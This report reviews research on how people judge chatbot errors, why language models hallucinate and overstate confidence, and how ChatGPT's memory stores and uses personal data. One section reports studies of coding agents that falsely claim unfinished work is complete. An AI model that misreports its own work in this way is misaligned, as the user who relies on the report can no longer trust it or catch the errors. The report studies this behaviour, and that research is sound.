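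A common explanation for algorithm aversion is that people expect machines to be almost perfect, so a machine's error surprises them more than a colleague's would. Users may not expect this of chatbots, since they see them make mistakes early and often. Algorithm aversion also concerns how people judge a machine's error compared with a person's, which is separate from how they judge different kinds of failure. People could judge a chatbot more harshly than a colleague for getting a date wrong, and still judge both more harshly for keeping a hidden record than for the wrong date.

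César Hidalgo draws on a wider range of acts to conclude that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their results. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) summarises more than 80 randomised experiments in which people reacted to the same actions by humans or machines. Hidalgo's book *How Humans Judge Machines* uses such comparisons with people in the United States. Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines* explains the model behind his conclusion. People judge a human by the harm multiplied by the perceived intention, so an accident counts for much less than a deliberate injury. They judge a machine almost entirely by the harm, so a lack of intention does little to excuse it.

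Whether people judge a machine or a human more harshly depends on the act. In *Trusting machines versus humans. We must understand the difference*, Hidalgo (2021) reports that when someone gets physically hurt, people tend to see a machine as more harmful than a human who does the same thing. For biased decisions, people rated human bias as slightly more harmful and less moral than machine bias.

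If users judged chatbots purely by outcomes, the claim about forgiveness would often be wrong. They would object strongly to a wrong answer that cost somebody money, but hardly mind a secretly stored conversation that nobody read. The students' reaction to the email is evidence that people don't judge purely by outcomes, because they objected to a competent message that had done no harm. Still, the student who wanted a final review was worried about what the email might have left out, and someone who cares mainly about results can also dislike a procedure that makes bad ones more likely.

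### Equal losses in a trust game

Unlike the two agent studies, Alarcon, Hamdan and colleagues (2022) equalised the harm in *Trust Violations in Human-Human and Human-Robot Interactions*. Each of their 44 participants had $50 and lent between $1 and $13 per round to a "runner", who used the loan to collect boxes in a virtual maze and then decided how much of the earnings to send back. Some participants believed the runner was a person in another room, and others played with a small humanoid robot. In fact, the researchers had recorded all the runner's moves in advance.

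After two normal rounds, the runner let the participant down twice in a row. For some participants, it performed badly, running into buildings and searching areas without boxes. For others, it mainly collected boxes whose earnings only the runner could keep. For the rest, it performed well but returned less than it had promised. Participants got the same amount of money back in every case, so only the reason for the loss differed.

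The bad performance lowered ratings of the runner's ability more than the selfish choice or the broken promise did. Ratings of benevolence and integrity fell by similar amounts regardless of the reason. Participants also lent less money as the game went on, and the reason for their losses had no detectable effect on this measure of trust.

This is direct but weak evidence against the claim. The study had three kinds of failure and two kinds of partner, with only about seven people in each combination, and Alarcon and colleagues say the sample was too small for confident conclusions. The game also depends heavily on the runner's skill, so people may have cared about competence more than they would elsewhere. And because a robot has no use for money, participants may have been puzzled rather than offended when it kept some.

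One result went against algorithm aversion. After the failures, participants lent more to the robot than to the human, although Alarcon and colleagues had expected them to be less forgiving of a robot's poor performance.

Other work from the same group fits the idea that people blame machines more for errors and less for bad intentions. Alarcon, Lyons and colleagues (2024) found in *Affective Responses to Trust Violations in a Human-Autonomy Teaming Context* that a robot's poor performance reduced people's positive feelings more than a human's did, while selfishness or dishonesty reduced them more when the partner was human. Failures of ability also had stronger effects on negative feelings than failures of integrity. In a final report, the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL, 2021), where Alarcon works, likewise concluded that performance failures had much stronger effects than failures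 of benevolence or integrity.

People's feelings and ratings did not always match their behaviour. Alarcon, Capiola and colleagues (2023) found in *Differential biases in human-human versus human-robot interactions* that people rated humans and robots differently on all three grounds for trust but did not treat them differently in a trust game. These experiments come from one research group, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same result from independent teams would be.

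Other researchers have concluded the opposite about machines. *Moral-Trust Violation vs Performance-Trust Violation by a Robot* (2021) cites earlier work by Clark and colleagues in which people lost more trust in automation after failures of integrity than after failures of competence. In a military simulation that also held the harm constant, Kox and colleagues found that trust in both robots and humans was harder to repair after a deliberate choice than after an error.

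None of the robot experiments included a company with something to gain. A robot that keeps money has no obvious motive, but a provider that keeps conversations may want to use them to train its next model or sell advertising. If users judge hidden data practices by that motive, experiments on robots will underestimate how much those practices damage trust.

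## When does a confident wrong answer cost a chatbot its users' trust?

Users lose trust in a chatbot over a confident wrong answer mainly when they find out it was wrong. In recent experiments, people who never learned the right answers kept following an assistant that had been wrong every time. People who did learn them lost a good deal of trust, but mostly because of the error itself, and the confident presentation added only a little to the loss.

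### Why language models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a language model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. Researchers call plausible falsehoods like these hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, trace them to two stages of training.

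During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to produce text that resembles an enormous collection of existing text. Models learn spelling and grammar well because these follow patterns, but birthdays don't, so a model has to learn each one separately. Einstein's birthday appears in many documents, but an ordinary person's might appear only in an obituary. The share of facts that appear exactly once helps estimate how many never appear at all, just as a birdwatcher who has seen many species only once has probably missed others. Kalai and colleagues use this idea to prove a lower limit on errors. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if every document is accurate.

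A model could escape this limit by answering "I don't know". Developers could encourage that in the second stage, post-training, when they refine the model for use. But benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, mostly discourage it. A typical benchmark awards one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of being right therefore averages 0.3 points by guessing and none by admitting that it doesn't know. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined marked answers this way. Developers who pick models by their scores will tend to pick the ones that guess. This explains why guessing persists, but not how much of any particular chatbot's error rate comes from grading.

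A chatbot's wording often doesn't show that its answer is a guess. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes earlier research in which models reported an average confidence of 94%, whatever the quality of their explanations. According to the research reviewed in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), phrases like "I think" or "probably" don't reliably track a model's internal confidence, the probability it assigns to its own answer.

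### Calibration

A chatbot is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues compare this to weather forecasting. When a good forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time.

Suppose the caterer puts the same 100 questions to two chatbots, and each answers 78 correctly. The first gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 54 of them right. It gives the other 40 with 60% confidence and gets 24 right, so it is perfectly calibrated. The second gives every answer with 99% confidence, which overstates its accuracy by 21 percentage points. The caterer can catch 16 of the first chatbot's 22 errors by checking only the 40 less confident answers, but the second chatbot's confidence doesn't help her choose which answers to check.

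Besides calibration, the caterer needs the chatbot to state higher confidence in its right answers than in its wrong ones. A chatbot that is right 78% of the time and claims to be 78% sure of every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence doesn't help the caterer find the errors.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 122 people in the United States a series of questions with a model's answers and explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People generally overestimated the models' accuracy and were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, a model's internal confidence was higher for the right one at least 75% of the time. Participants' confidence was higher for the right one about 60% of the time, compared with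 50% for pure guessing. The models' internal probabilities therefore contained useful information about likely errors that readers did not receive.

In a second set of experiments, longer explanations made people more confident without making them better at spotting errors. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all now old, so the size of the gap may have changed.

### Errors that users never notice

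People often ask a chatbot about things they don't know, which makes its mistakes hard for them to catch. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested what happens when nobody corrects those mistakes. Students answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. In the first four conversations, the assistant always argued for the right answer with some students and always for the wrong one with others. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student's original answer.

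In an experiment with 128 students who got no feedback, the assistant that had given four wrong answers persuaded 89% of students in the last conversation, and the one that had given four right answers persuaded 90%. Persuasion was easy because the students had felt unsure about the last question. A later experiment used the answer that each student was most confidently right about. Without feedback, the assistant that had always been wrong still persuaded 48% of students to abandon that answer, compared with 38% for the one that had always been right, a difference that could easily be chance.

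The students in the first of these experiments rated the unreliable assistant as wrong more often than the reliable one, but they still followed its advice just as much.

*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found a similar problem with the reasoning that models give for their answers. People who missed a flaw in the reasoning reported more trust than people who spotted it. Participants found contradictions and invented facts easier to spot than omissions. These results weaken one common argument for the claim about forgiveness, because users who go on trusting a chatbot that makes many errors may have missed the errors rather than forgiven them.

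### Errors that users discover

Jones and colleagues also ran versions in which students learned the right answer after each conversation. When the last question was one that students had confidently got right, an assistant with a perfect record persuaded 67% of them and one that had always been wrong persuaded 21%. Reliance generally started high and fell as students saw errors. But in the first experiment, where students felt unsure about the last question, an assistant they had seen fail four times in a row still persuaded 61%.

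The researchers then compared a model with human advisers, who were other participants recruited online. The model persuaded 90% of people when it had been right in every earlier conversation, and 55% when it had been right in half of them. Human advisers with the same records persuaded 51% and 45%, a difference that was not significant. A mixed record therefore reduced the model's persuasiveness more than a person's, which fits the idea of algorithm aversion. However, the model's drop started from a higher level, and even after its errors it was no less persuasive than the human advisers.

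These experiments measured reliance, but in *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) asked about trust directly. They showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of one chatbot answer about a physics problem, snake plant care or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5, learned whether the answer was right, and rated it again. Most saw an answer with some mark of high or low confidence, and in this group trust fell by an average of 1.42 points after a wrong answer and rose by 0.45 after a right one.

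Trust fell most when the wrong answer was marked as high-confidence, but confidence had a far smaller effect than being wrong. Averaged over right and wrong answers, trust fell only 0.15 points more with high confidence than with low.

People expect to react more strongly than this. Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight AI users aged 16 to 29, who regarded a confident wrong answer as a serious failure. One said it would make them "very mad" and that they would probably stop using AI. The experiment may have understated such reactions, because participants saw a stranger's conversation and nobody had acted on the answer. A user who had filed a tax return two weeks late because of the answer, and paid a penalty, would have more reason to be angry.

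### Poor skill or dishonesty?

Users who learn that a chatbot's confidence was unfounded may doubt its ability, because it misjudged how reliable its answer was, or its integrity, because it presented a guess as fact.

Jones and colleagues asked students how likely it was that the assistant's false statements were accidental errors, and how likely it was that somebody had instructed it to mislead them. On a seven-point scale, students who had watched the assistant fail every time rated error at 5.7 and deception at 5.9 on average. Those who had seen it fail half the time rated both at 4.9. Both groups found the two explanations about equally plausible, although the researchers had instructed the assistant to argue for false answers.

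This is evidence against treating confident errors as purely a matter of skill, but the questions were about false statements in general, not unjustified certainty. Repeated failures in a psychology experiment may also arouse more suspicion than one wrong date from a chatbot at home.

How users judge a confident wrong answer probably depends on what they took the confidence to mean. Some of the people Warren and colleagues interviewed read a confidence percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others read it as the proportion of the answer that was accurate, or that came from the cited source. One assumed that a very confident chatbot had already double-checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to.

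Someone who reads "90%" as a probability should expect one such answer in ten to be wrong, and can put an error down to bad luck. But a user who believes the chatbot has checked the answer will see the same error as a false claim about what it did, which is much closer to dishonesty. This is an inference from eight interviews, and testing it would take an experiment that gave people different explanations of the percentage.

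### Work that agents report but have not done

Agents sometimes claim to have done work that they haven't. These false reports are harder to excuse as ignorance than a wrong tax date, because the agent's own log usually records what happened. They are also common, making up 10.3% of the failures that Mittal and colleagues collected from Reddit.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) examined cases in which an agent's account did not match its work. About 69% of the false claims, 235 in all, overstated what the agent had achieved. In one case, an agent had to replace text boxes with a drop-down menu and reported that all the changes were in place, although two other controls on the same page still used text boxes. Other claims went beyond the evidence. One agent tested a program without using its actual services, then gave an assurance that the program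 would start normally, which looks more like a confident guess than a lie.

An agent's admission of failure seems to be more reliable than its claim of success. *AgentSWE* (2026) compared the final reports of agents that built or improved other agents with records of what they had done. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed the work was complete. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure proved false. In a separate editing task, the records contradicted the delivered agent's own account in 13 of 33 runs.

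*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 20,574 coding sessions. Inaccurate self-reports made up about 23% of the misaligned behaviour that researchers found in those sessions. The paper also notes that Anthropic and OpenAI now look for false claims of success in their own models.

The grading problem that Kalai and colleagues describe may contribute. SWE-bench, one of their nine all-or-nothing benchmarks, checks whether an agent's code passes a set of tests, so an agent gets no credit for honestly reporting that its work is unfinished. A user who has to check everything an agent claims to have done loses much of the benefit of delegating.

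### How often chatbots are wrong, and how often people check

Error rates vary by task. If Kalai and colleagues are right, a model should make few errors about famous people and many about obscure ones. In a study published by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC in October 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters assessed about 3,000 answers about news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers and major inaccuracies in 20%. Providers have since replaced those models. The 13 contradicted accounts out of 33 in *AgentSWE* come from 2026 models, but they concern difficult programming work and don't measure errors about tax dates.

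Users' own estimates of how often chatbots are wrong cover all kinds of tasks but miss errors nobody noticed. In May 2025, Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least monthly. In the previous 30 days, 81% had received an answer they knew or believed was inaccurate, and 19% said this happened quite or very often.

Almost everyone in the survey said they checked answers at least some of the time. Only 39 people said they never did, and 14 said they always did. The most common methods included searching online and looking at the chatbot's sources. Asking the chatbot how confident it was ranked near the bottom. Several of the researchers worked at Meta, which has its own chatbot, although the lead author is at the University of Copenhagen.

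Users seem less careful in real conversations than in the survey. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* analysed users' replies to 368,644 answers that contained something checkable. In 28.7% of cases the user asked for evidence or disputed the answer, and in the rest the user carried on. Some of those users may have checked elsewhere, which the records would not show. Questioning was also uneven across conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of longer conversations, users questioned at least 70% of the answers.

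Checking is harder when an answer mentions evidence without showing it. In the same study, 31.9% of answers appeared to refer to research, experts or other authorities, but only 1.33% included a web address. The first figure is probably too high, because about a third of the references in a small manual check were false alarms. The second may be too low, because exported conversations can lose links that were visible on screen. Even so, the gap is wide enough to suggest that answers often refer to evidence without giving users a way to inspect it.

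### What the remedies achieve and cost

Stating uncertainty can help if the wording matches the model's real chance of being right. Steyvers and colleagues had another 179 people read explanations that began with phrases such as "I am sure" or "I am not sure", then kept only the ratings in which the phrase matched the model's internal confidence. In this subset, people were better at judging whether the model's answers were right. Their own answers to the questions did not improve, however, because they lacked the knowledge to replace an answer they doubted.

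In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, marks of confidence had much weaker effects. People rated the accuracy of answers marked as high confidence at 3.77 out of 5, and that of answers marked as low confidence at 3.62. The researchers attached both marks to right and wrong answers alike, so the marks could not help anybody find the errors, and the experiment does not show how useful accurate marks would be. It does show that such marks sway people only slightly, and that unwarranted doubt makes people trust correct answers less. Warren and colleagues cite earlier work in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer led people to rely less on wrong answers but also to reject more right ones.

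General warnings are easy for providers to add but seem to achieve very little. The students in the experiments by Jones and colleagues had all read that their adviser "may not always be correct" and that they should think critically, yet most still followed bad advice when they got no feedback. In a German experiment, 508 adults read a chatbot's answers about sunscreen, some with a disclaimer that its data sources were unknown. The disclaimer made no significant difference to how trustworthy they found the chatbot, and more than half of the participants failed a check on whether they remembered being told about the data. They had viewed the material only once, and a user who sees the same line under every answer for months has even less reason to read it.

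A chatbot can avoid giving a false answer by saying that it doesn't know. To encourage this, Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state a confidence threshold *t* in their instructions. A right answer would earn one point, "I don't know" would earn zero, and a wrong answer would lose *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer would lose nine points. A model that is 80% sure should then say "I don't know", because answering would earn 0.8 − (0.2 × 9) = −1 point on average. A model that is 95% sure should answer, because it would earn 0.95 − (0.05 × 9) = 0.5 points on average.

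A chatbot that abstains when it is unsure answers fewer questions, including some that it would have got right. On today's benchmarks it would also score worse than an otherwise identical model that always guessed. Users may not welcome abstention either. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, a refusal roughly doubled the odds that the user would dispute the reply instead of carrying on. Those refusals included both questions that the chatbot could not answer and requests that it would not fulfil, so the result is only a rough guide to how users react to abstention.

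Sources let users check an answer, but they leave the checking to the user and can reassure people who never look at them. The people Warren and colleagues interviewed wanted sources but admitted to skipping them when in a hurry. Some had followed links to websites that didn't exist. In the experiment, showing source icons under an answer produced slightly more initial trust than showing a confidence percentage, but there was no sign that it helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

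Telling people that an answer was wrong had by far the largest effect. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, only students who got feedback learned to rely less on the worse assistant. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, the differences between the marks and labels disappeared once participants knew whether the answer was right. The researchers gave participants this information immediately, but people rarely get it so quickly in ordinary life. A passenger who relied on Air Canada's chatbot for advice on bereavement fares, for example, discovered the error only when the airline refused him a refund.

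A provider could supply some of this feedback itself, for instance by telling the caterer on Tuesday that the tax date the chatbot gave on Monday was wrong. It would have to detect the error and accept that admitting it will reduce the user's trust. A user who never hears about the error will probably keep trusting the chatbot, so providers have a commercial reason to say nothing.

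## How does chatbot memory work, and why do users find it secretive?

Users can't find out what a chatbot has stored about them unless the provider shows them. For two years ChatGPT kept a list of memories that users could read, and many who read it disliked what they found. In 2026 OpenAI made the default a summary, which leaves out some details. Even so, many people want a chatbot that remembers more, and some find that the memory controls aren't worth the effort.

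### How a request becomes a memory

A language model doesn't remember earlier conversations by itself. Each time a user sends a message, the software combines the provider's instructions and the conversation so far into one text, which the model continues. Memory works by adding notes about the user to that text.

In February 2024, when OpenAI was still testing ChatGPT's memory feature, the software developer Simon Willison extracted the instructions that ChatGPT received at the start of every conversation. They gave the model a tool called "bio" for recording information about the user, and anything it recorded would be included in its input in later conversations (Willison, 2024). Users could read these notes, which OpenAI calls saved memories, and delete them one by one.

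A chatbot can turn a single request into a lasting fact about the user. Suppose the caterer types "Give me bands like Nirvana" while choosing music for a client's party. She might dislike Nirvana, but *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a request like this had produced the saved memory "User likes Nirvana." Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025) describes a journalist who once asked for a vegetarian meal plan without lentils, after which ChatGPT remembered a dislike of lentils.

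In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process that picks out information from a user's past chats without being asked. The company calls this "dreaming", and in June 2026 it announced a much more capable version in *Dreaming*. The new version combines details from many conversations and revises them over time. For example, a note that someone is going to Singapore in July later becomes a note that they went.

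Under the new system, the caterer might not find a separate entry about Nirvana. The information could appear in a general description of her tastes, or ChatGPT could use it without showing it in the summary. OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, describes the summary as a high-level view that may omit details OpenAI considers less relevant or unsuitable. Users can also ask ChatGPT what it remembers, and some can switch back to the older list.

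OpenAI made the change partly because saved memories went out of date. In its own tests, the new system was better at recalling facts, following preferences and accounting for the passage of time. But some users had valued the list because they could see exactly what was on it. In the OpenAI forum thread *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, one user says they had used the entries as configuration settings and calls the change very disruptive.

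### How a memory reaches an answer

When the caterer starts a new chat, ChatGPT looks for relevant information when that is likely to improve the response, according to OpenAI, rather than searching her whole history for every reply. Depending on her plan and country, it can draw on past chats, saved memories, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail. The software then gives the model what it selected along with her question. If she asks for a wedding playlist, the model may suggest grunge because of a note she has never seen, even though the couple prefer jazz. ChatGPT can also use memory when it searches the web, for instance by adding her diet to a search for restaurants.

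Users therefore often notice a memory only when it appears in an answer. In April 2025 TechCrunch reported that ChatGPT had begun addressing some people by name while working through their problems. Several said they had never told it their name, and some said they had switched memory off. Willison called this creepy and unnecessary. Users' names were hardly secret, but seeing them used without explanation left people wondering what other information the chatbot had about them.

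OpenAI now says that ChatGPT may use the name on a person's account when the setting for referring to past chats is on. That could explain why it used the names of people who had never typed them in a chat, but not why it did so for people who had turned memory off. The episode is only weak evidence about users in general, because it rests on a small number of public complaints and other people didn't mind.

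An experiment suggests that people can also feel uneasy when a chatbot openly recalls what they told it. In *Comparing How a Chatbot References User Utterances from Previous Chatting Sessions* (2023), participants talked to a chatbot about dental flossing over three weeks. Those whose earlier words the chatbot quoted exactly had more privacy concerns than those with whom it never mentioned earlier sessions. Making memory more visible may therefore worry some users more, at least at first.

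### What deletion removes

A single fact can exist in several places, and most of OpenAI's controls affect only some of them. This is how the controls worked in late October 2026:

| What the user does | What it removes or stops | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Selects "Don't mention this again" | Reduces future references to the information | The chat, file or email it came from |
| Deletes a chat | The chat | Any separate saved memory made from it |
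| Deletes a saved memory | Its use in future personalisation | Mentions in past chats, and possibly a log for up to 30 days |
| Turns off reference to past chats | Information derived from those chats, within 30 days | The chats themselves and any saved memories |
| Selects "Delete and turn off memory" | The remembered information shown in the summary, and further use of memory | Past chats |
| Disconnects an app | Future access to the app | Past chats that already used its content |

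To remove the Nirvana preference completely, the caterer would have to delete the saved memory, the original chat, any mention in the summary and any stored file that contains it. If she deleted only the memory, the background process might derive the preference from the chat again. OpenAI also warns that deletions can take time to spread through the system.

When memory is off, OpenAI still allows limited use of past context for safety and security in rare, high-risk situations. A separate setting controls whether the company may use personal chats and memories to improve its models.

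The wording of these controls can mislead users. Someone who selects "Don't mention this again" might reasonably think that ChatGPT has deleted the information, when it has only become less likely to bring it up. This could leave users worse informed than before, because they would no longer be reminded that the information was still stored.

### What two audits found

Two research groups have examined ChatGPT's memories using data that people downloaded from OpenAI and donated. Both datasets predate the June 2026 redesign, so they show what went into the older list rather than what the new summary contains.

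Dash and colleagues recruited 80 regular users, mostly in Europe and the United States. Sixty-five of them had stored memories, with 2,050 entries between them. Only 84 entries, or 4%, followed a message containing a phrase such as "remember" or "add to memory". The researchers concluded that ChatGPT had created the other 96% without being asked. OpenAI later described saved memories as relying on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember something, which fits poorly with this result.

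The search for key phrases could have missed requests that were worded differently, and the published examples are all English although most participants lived in Europe. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026), a larger audit, avoided much of this problem by searching for requests in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu and allowing for misspellings. It found almost the same result, with users not having asked for 95% of 7,051 memories.

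Dash and colleagues also used a language model to label what the entries contained. According to its labels, 28% contained personal data as European law defines it, a broad category that includes names, and about 7% contained data in the law's specially protected categories, most often health. These figures are approximate, because when two of the researchers labelled a sample by hand, their labels matched the model's only 74% of the time on average.

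The model classified 52% of entries as containing psychological information. Nearly three-quarters of these recorded desires, which included ordinary preferences and goals, so a note that a user likes Nirvana would probably count. Other entries were much more intimate, such as a note that a user had felt lonely despite having friends and family.

Dash and colleagues describe 84% of memories as directly grounded in what users had said. The figure comes from comparing the words in each entry with the user's history, including earlier memories that ChatGPT had written. The overlap fell to 63% when entries were compared only with what the user had written in the same conversation. In a separate check, a language model classified 77% of the memories as stated by users, either directly or in different words, another 14% as reasonable inferences, and the rest as weakly supported or unsupported.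 The Nirvana entry was in the weakly supported group. Some of the unsupported entries may have come from uploaded files that the language model couldn't access.

Most memories therefore seem to have been fairly accurate, but accuracy doesn't prevent a privacy surprise and may even make it worse. The caterer would be more troubled by a correct note about her illness than by a wrong one about her taste in music.

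### Health information in memory

OpenAI says in its help pages that it trains ChatGPT not to remember sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user explicitly asks. Yet Dash and colleagues found health information in ChatGPT's memories of 35% of their participants.

Zaman and Hoque examined health information more closely in 179,057 conversations donated in February 2026 by 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. A language model classified about 21% of the conversations, and 41% of the memories, as containing personal health information. The figure for memories is probably too high, because the same model gave 82% of memories its "no risk" score, which its instructions reserved for text with no personal health information. Most of the supposed health disclosures in memory were details such as age, gender or occupation. The model was also instructed to treat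 any symptom as the user's own unless the user said otherwise.

Zaman and Hoque argue that memory disproportionately keeps the most sensitive health information. Their figures don't support this, since about 3.6% of both conversations and memories fell into the two highest risk levels. They make a stronger case that memory strips away context. In their examples, with details altered to protect users, memory records a question about a passing symptom as an ongoing condition. They don't report how often this happens.

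Researchers may find it harder to repeat these audits on the new system because, according to Zaman and Hoque, the data that users can download no longer seems to include memory entries. If so, outsiders have less evidence about memory now that more of it works in the background.

### What people think memory is

Many users have only a vague idea of how chatbot memory works. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 people in China, mostly students, for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* and found four broad views. Some thought memory lasted only for a single conversation. Others believed their chats became part of the model's training data, or that the software summarised what they said and chose what to keep. Some, including an AI researcher, said they didn't know.

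These beliefs affect what people share. People who think a chatbot forgets everything when the window closes have little reason to hold back, but those who think every chat becomes training data may fear that strangers could see what they write. Both beliefs have some basis, since ChatGPT used to start afresh in each conversation, and OpenAI may train on personal chats and memories if the relevant setting is on.

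People who know that a chatbot has a memory may not know how to control what it remembers. *Biased or Personalized?* (2026) describes a study of software development with ChatGPT in which 15 of 20 participants knew that information could pass from one conversation to another, but only 12 were familiar with features such as Memory or Temporary Chat. After seeing their stored memories, some said they might be more careful about what they shared. Others were happy with memory as long as it made the answers more useful.

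The most direct evidence of a privacy surprise is *AI Never Forgets*, for which Chen, Molina and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 ChatGPT users. Most were unpleasantly surprised when they learned what ChatGPT remembered about them. They thought its memory was more detailed and accurate than a person's, and that it never forgot. The Nirvana entry suggests that they may have overestimated its accuracy. The interviews don't measure how much trust people lost, or compare their reaction with their response to a wrong answer.

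People also object to memories that no law would class as sensitive. In *What should AI forget?*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) collected 179 incidents from 146 people who had wanted a chatbot to forget something. They sorted the information into 15 categories, including health and finances but also poor self-image, conflicts with other people and moments of emotional vulnerability. A person might be happy for a chatbot to remember that they work in technology but not that they are looking for another job.

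Telling users to share less would not solve the problem. Some people in the survey needed to describe private matters to get useful advice about relationships, health or the law. Others wrote more than they intended because they were upset, drunk or short of sleep. The survey included only people who had wanted something forgotten, so it can't show how common that wish is.

### People who want more memory

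Memory can make chatbots more accessible to some disabled people. In *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 disabled adults in the United States, seven of whom welcomed a chatbot that remembered information about their disability or body. One blind participant was frustrated at having to keep telling a smart speaker that they couldn't see, and was about to pay for ChatGPT partly to avoid this. They wanted the chatbot to remember everything, as long as nobody else could get into the account.

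The same people also described memories turning up where they didn't belong. One had told a chatbot that caregivers prepared things for them in the morning. Whenever it later suggested a glass of water before bed, it added that the caregivers should loosen the bottle cap, even when no caregiver was there. The participant eventually gave up correcting it and now scrolls past the line. Another, who did research for clients, found that the chatbot had started treating the clients' details as the participant's own.

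Taheri and colleagues interpret these cases through contextual integrity, a theory that judges privacy by whether information moves in ways that suit the setting where it was shared. But the bottle cap case also looks like plain incompetence. The user didn't mind that the chatbot knew about the caregivers, only that it couldn't tell when they were relevant. Some complaints about memory are therefore about ordinary errors rather than secrecy or bad faith.

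How freely people shared information depended partly on who they thought they were talking to. Six participants thought mainly of a helpful chatbot that wouldn't judge them, and found it easier to talk to than people. Three thought mainly of the company that stored the conversation, and shared less than they would with a person they trusted. A privacy surprise could shift someone's attention from the chatbot to the company, though the study didn't test this.

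Users of companion chatbots, which offer friendship or romance, also value being remembered. Guo, He and Quan (2026), in *Before Bringing It Up*, interviewed eight such users about memory. One felt more immersed when a character remembered things unprompted, as if it were a real person. Another had been in a low mood, and two days later their companion asked if they were okay while they were happily singing karaoke. A third resented being treated as an introvert in every situation. In the last two cases, the chatbot's use of memory was meant to show care, but it came at the wrong moment or treated a passing state as a fixed trait.

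### Notices and visible sources

A chatbot could tell users whenever it stores something. OpenAI says ChatGPT already does this for saved memories, but when Zaman and Hoque tried it, the notice didn't always appear. They propose a short message beside the conversation with buttons to undo or edit the memory, but they haven't tested this design with users.

Such controls require a decision at a moment when people may not be able to make one. Eight of the participants interviewed by Taheri and colleagues discussed a control on each message for whether the chatbot should remember it, and four rejected the idea. One said they couldn't predict when a fact would be relevant. Another doubted they would use the control because they never noticed when the chatbot saved something. A notice is also harder to design for OpenAI's new system, because a summary drawn from many conversations isn't saved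 at one particular moment.

Showing users which memory shaped an answer avoids this difficulty because they can judge the memory by its effect. One participant in the interviews by Zhang and colleagues complained that ChatGPT showed when it updated its memory but never which memory it was using. All five people who discussed visible memory with Taheri and colleagues liked the idea, and one wanted the chatbot to explain why it was raising something at that moment. Xu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people rated a chatbot with memory more highly when they could see what it remembered.

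ChatGPT now has a version of this feature. Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* describes how users can see information that ChatGPT used to personalise an answer, and edit or delete it. The caterer could open the list under her wedding playlist, find the Nirvana chat and mark it as irrelevant. But OpenAI warns that the list may not show every factor behind a response. The tests it published with the redesign measure how well ChatGPT uses memories, not whether users understand or trust them.

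### Separate, temporary and expiring memories

Some users separate what chatbots remember about different parts of their lives. One participant in the study by Taheri and colleagues used different chatbots for business and personal life, because they found it harder to untangle mixed-up contexts than to explain something twice. They had also set up a separate persona for nutrition advice in Gemini, but its diet rules still appeared when they asked the ordinary chatbot where to go for dinner with a friend. OpenAI offers project-only memory, which prevents chats inside a project from referring to chats outside it, and vice versa.

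Expiry dates would suit information that matters only for a while. One participant in Taheri and colleagues' study wanted to tell a chatbot to forget a project once it was finished, and a user of a companion chatbot told Guo and colleagues that a week was long enough for it to remember a bad mood. Both were reacting to an idea that neither study tested.

ChatGPT and Gemini offer temporary chats, and Claude has a similar incognito mode. In ChatGPT, temporary chats don't create memories, but they can use existing ones unless the user selects "Unpersonalized" at the start. If the user later saves the chat, it becomes an ordinary one that memory can draw on. As Xu and colleagues point out, a more basic weakness is that people must choose the mode before they start, but many realise only afterwards that they have said something they want forgotten.

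Better deletion would help those people by letting them remove a fact from the list, the summary and everything derived from them with a single command, then confirming that it had gone. Participants in the survey by Xu and colleagues wanted such confirmation, and some had deleted information repeatedly without being sure that it had worked. But a confirmation message might not convince everyone. One person told Zhang and colleagues that they could delete a memory on their screen and still doubt that it had left the company's database. A better settings page can't settle that doubt, because only someone with access to the provider's systems can check.

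### Warnings and rules about what to store

Other remedies try to stop a chatbot from storing or using the wrong information. *Ghost of the past* (2024) proposes pointing out private information in memory so that users can deal with it. Dash and colleagues built Attribution Shield, a system that warns people what a chatbot might infer from a message and suggests a safer wording. For example, it changes "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" to a general question about strategies for quitting. More than 94% of the reworded messages avoided linking the sensitive information to the user.

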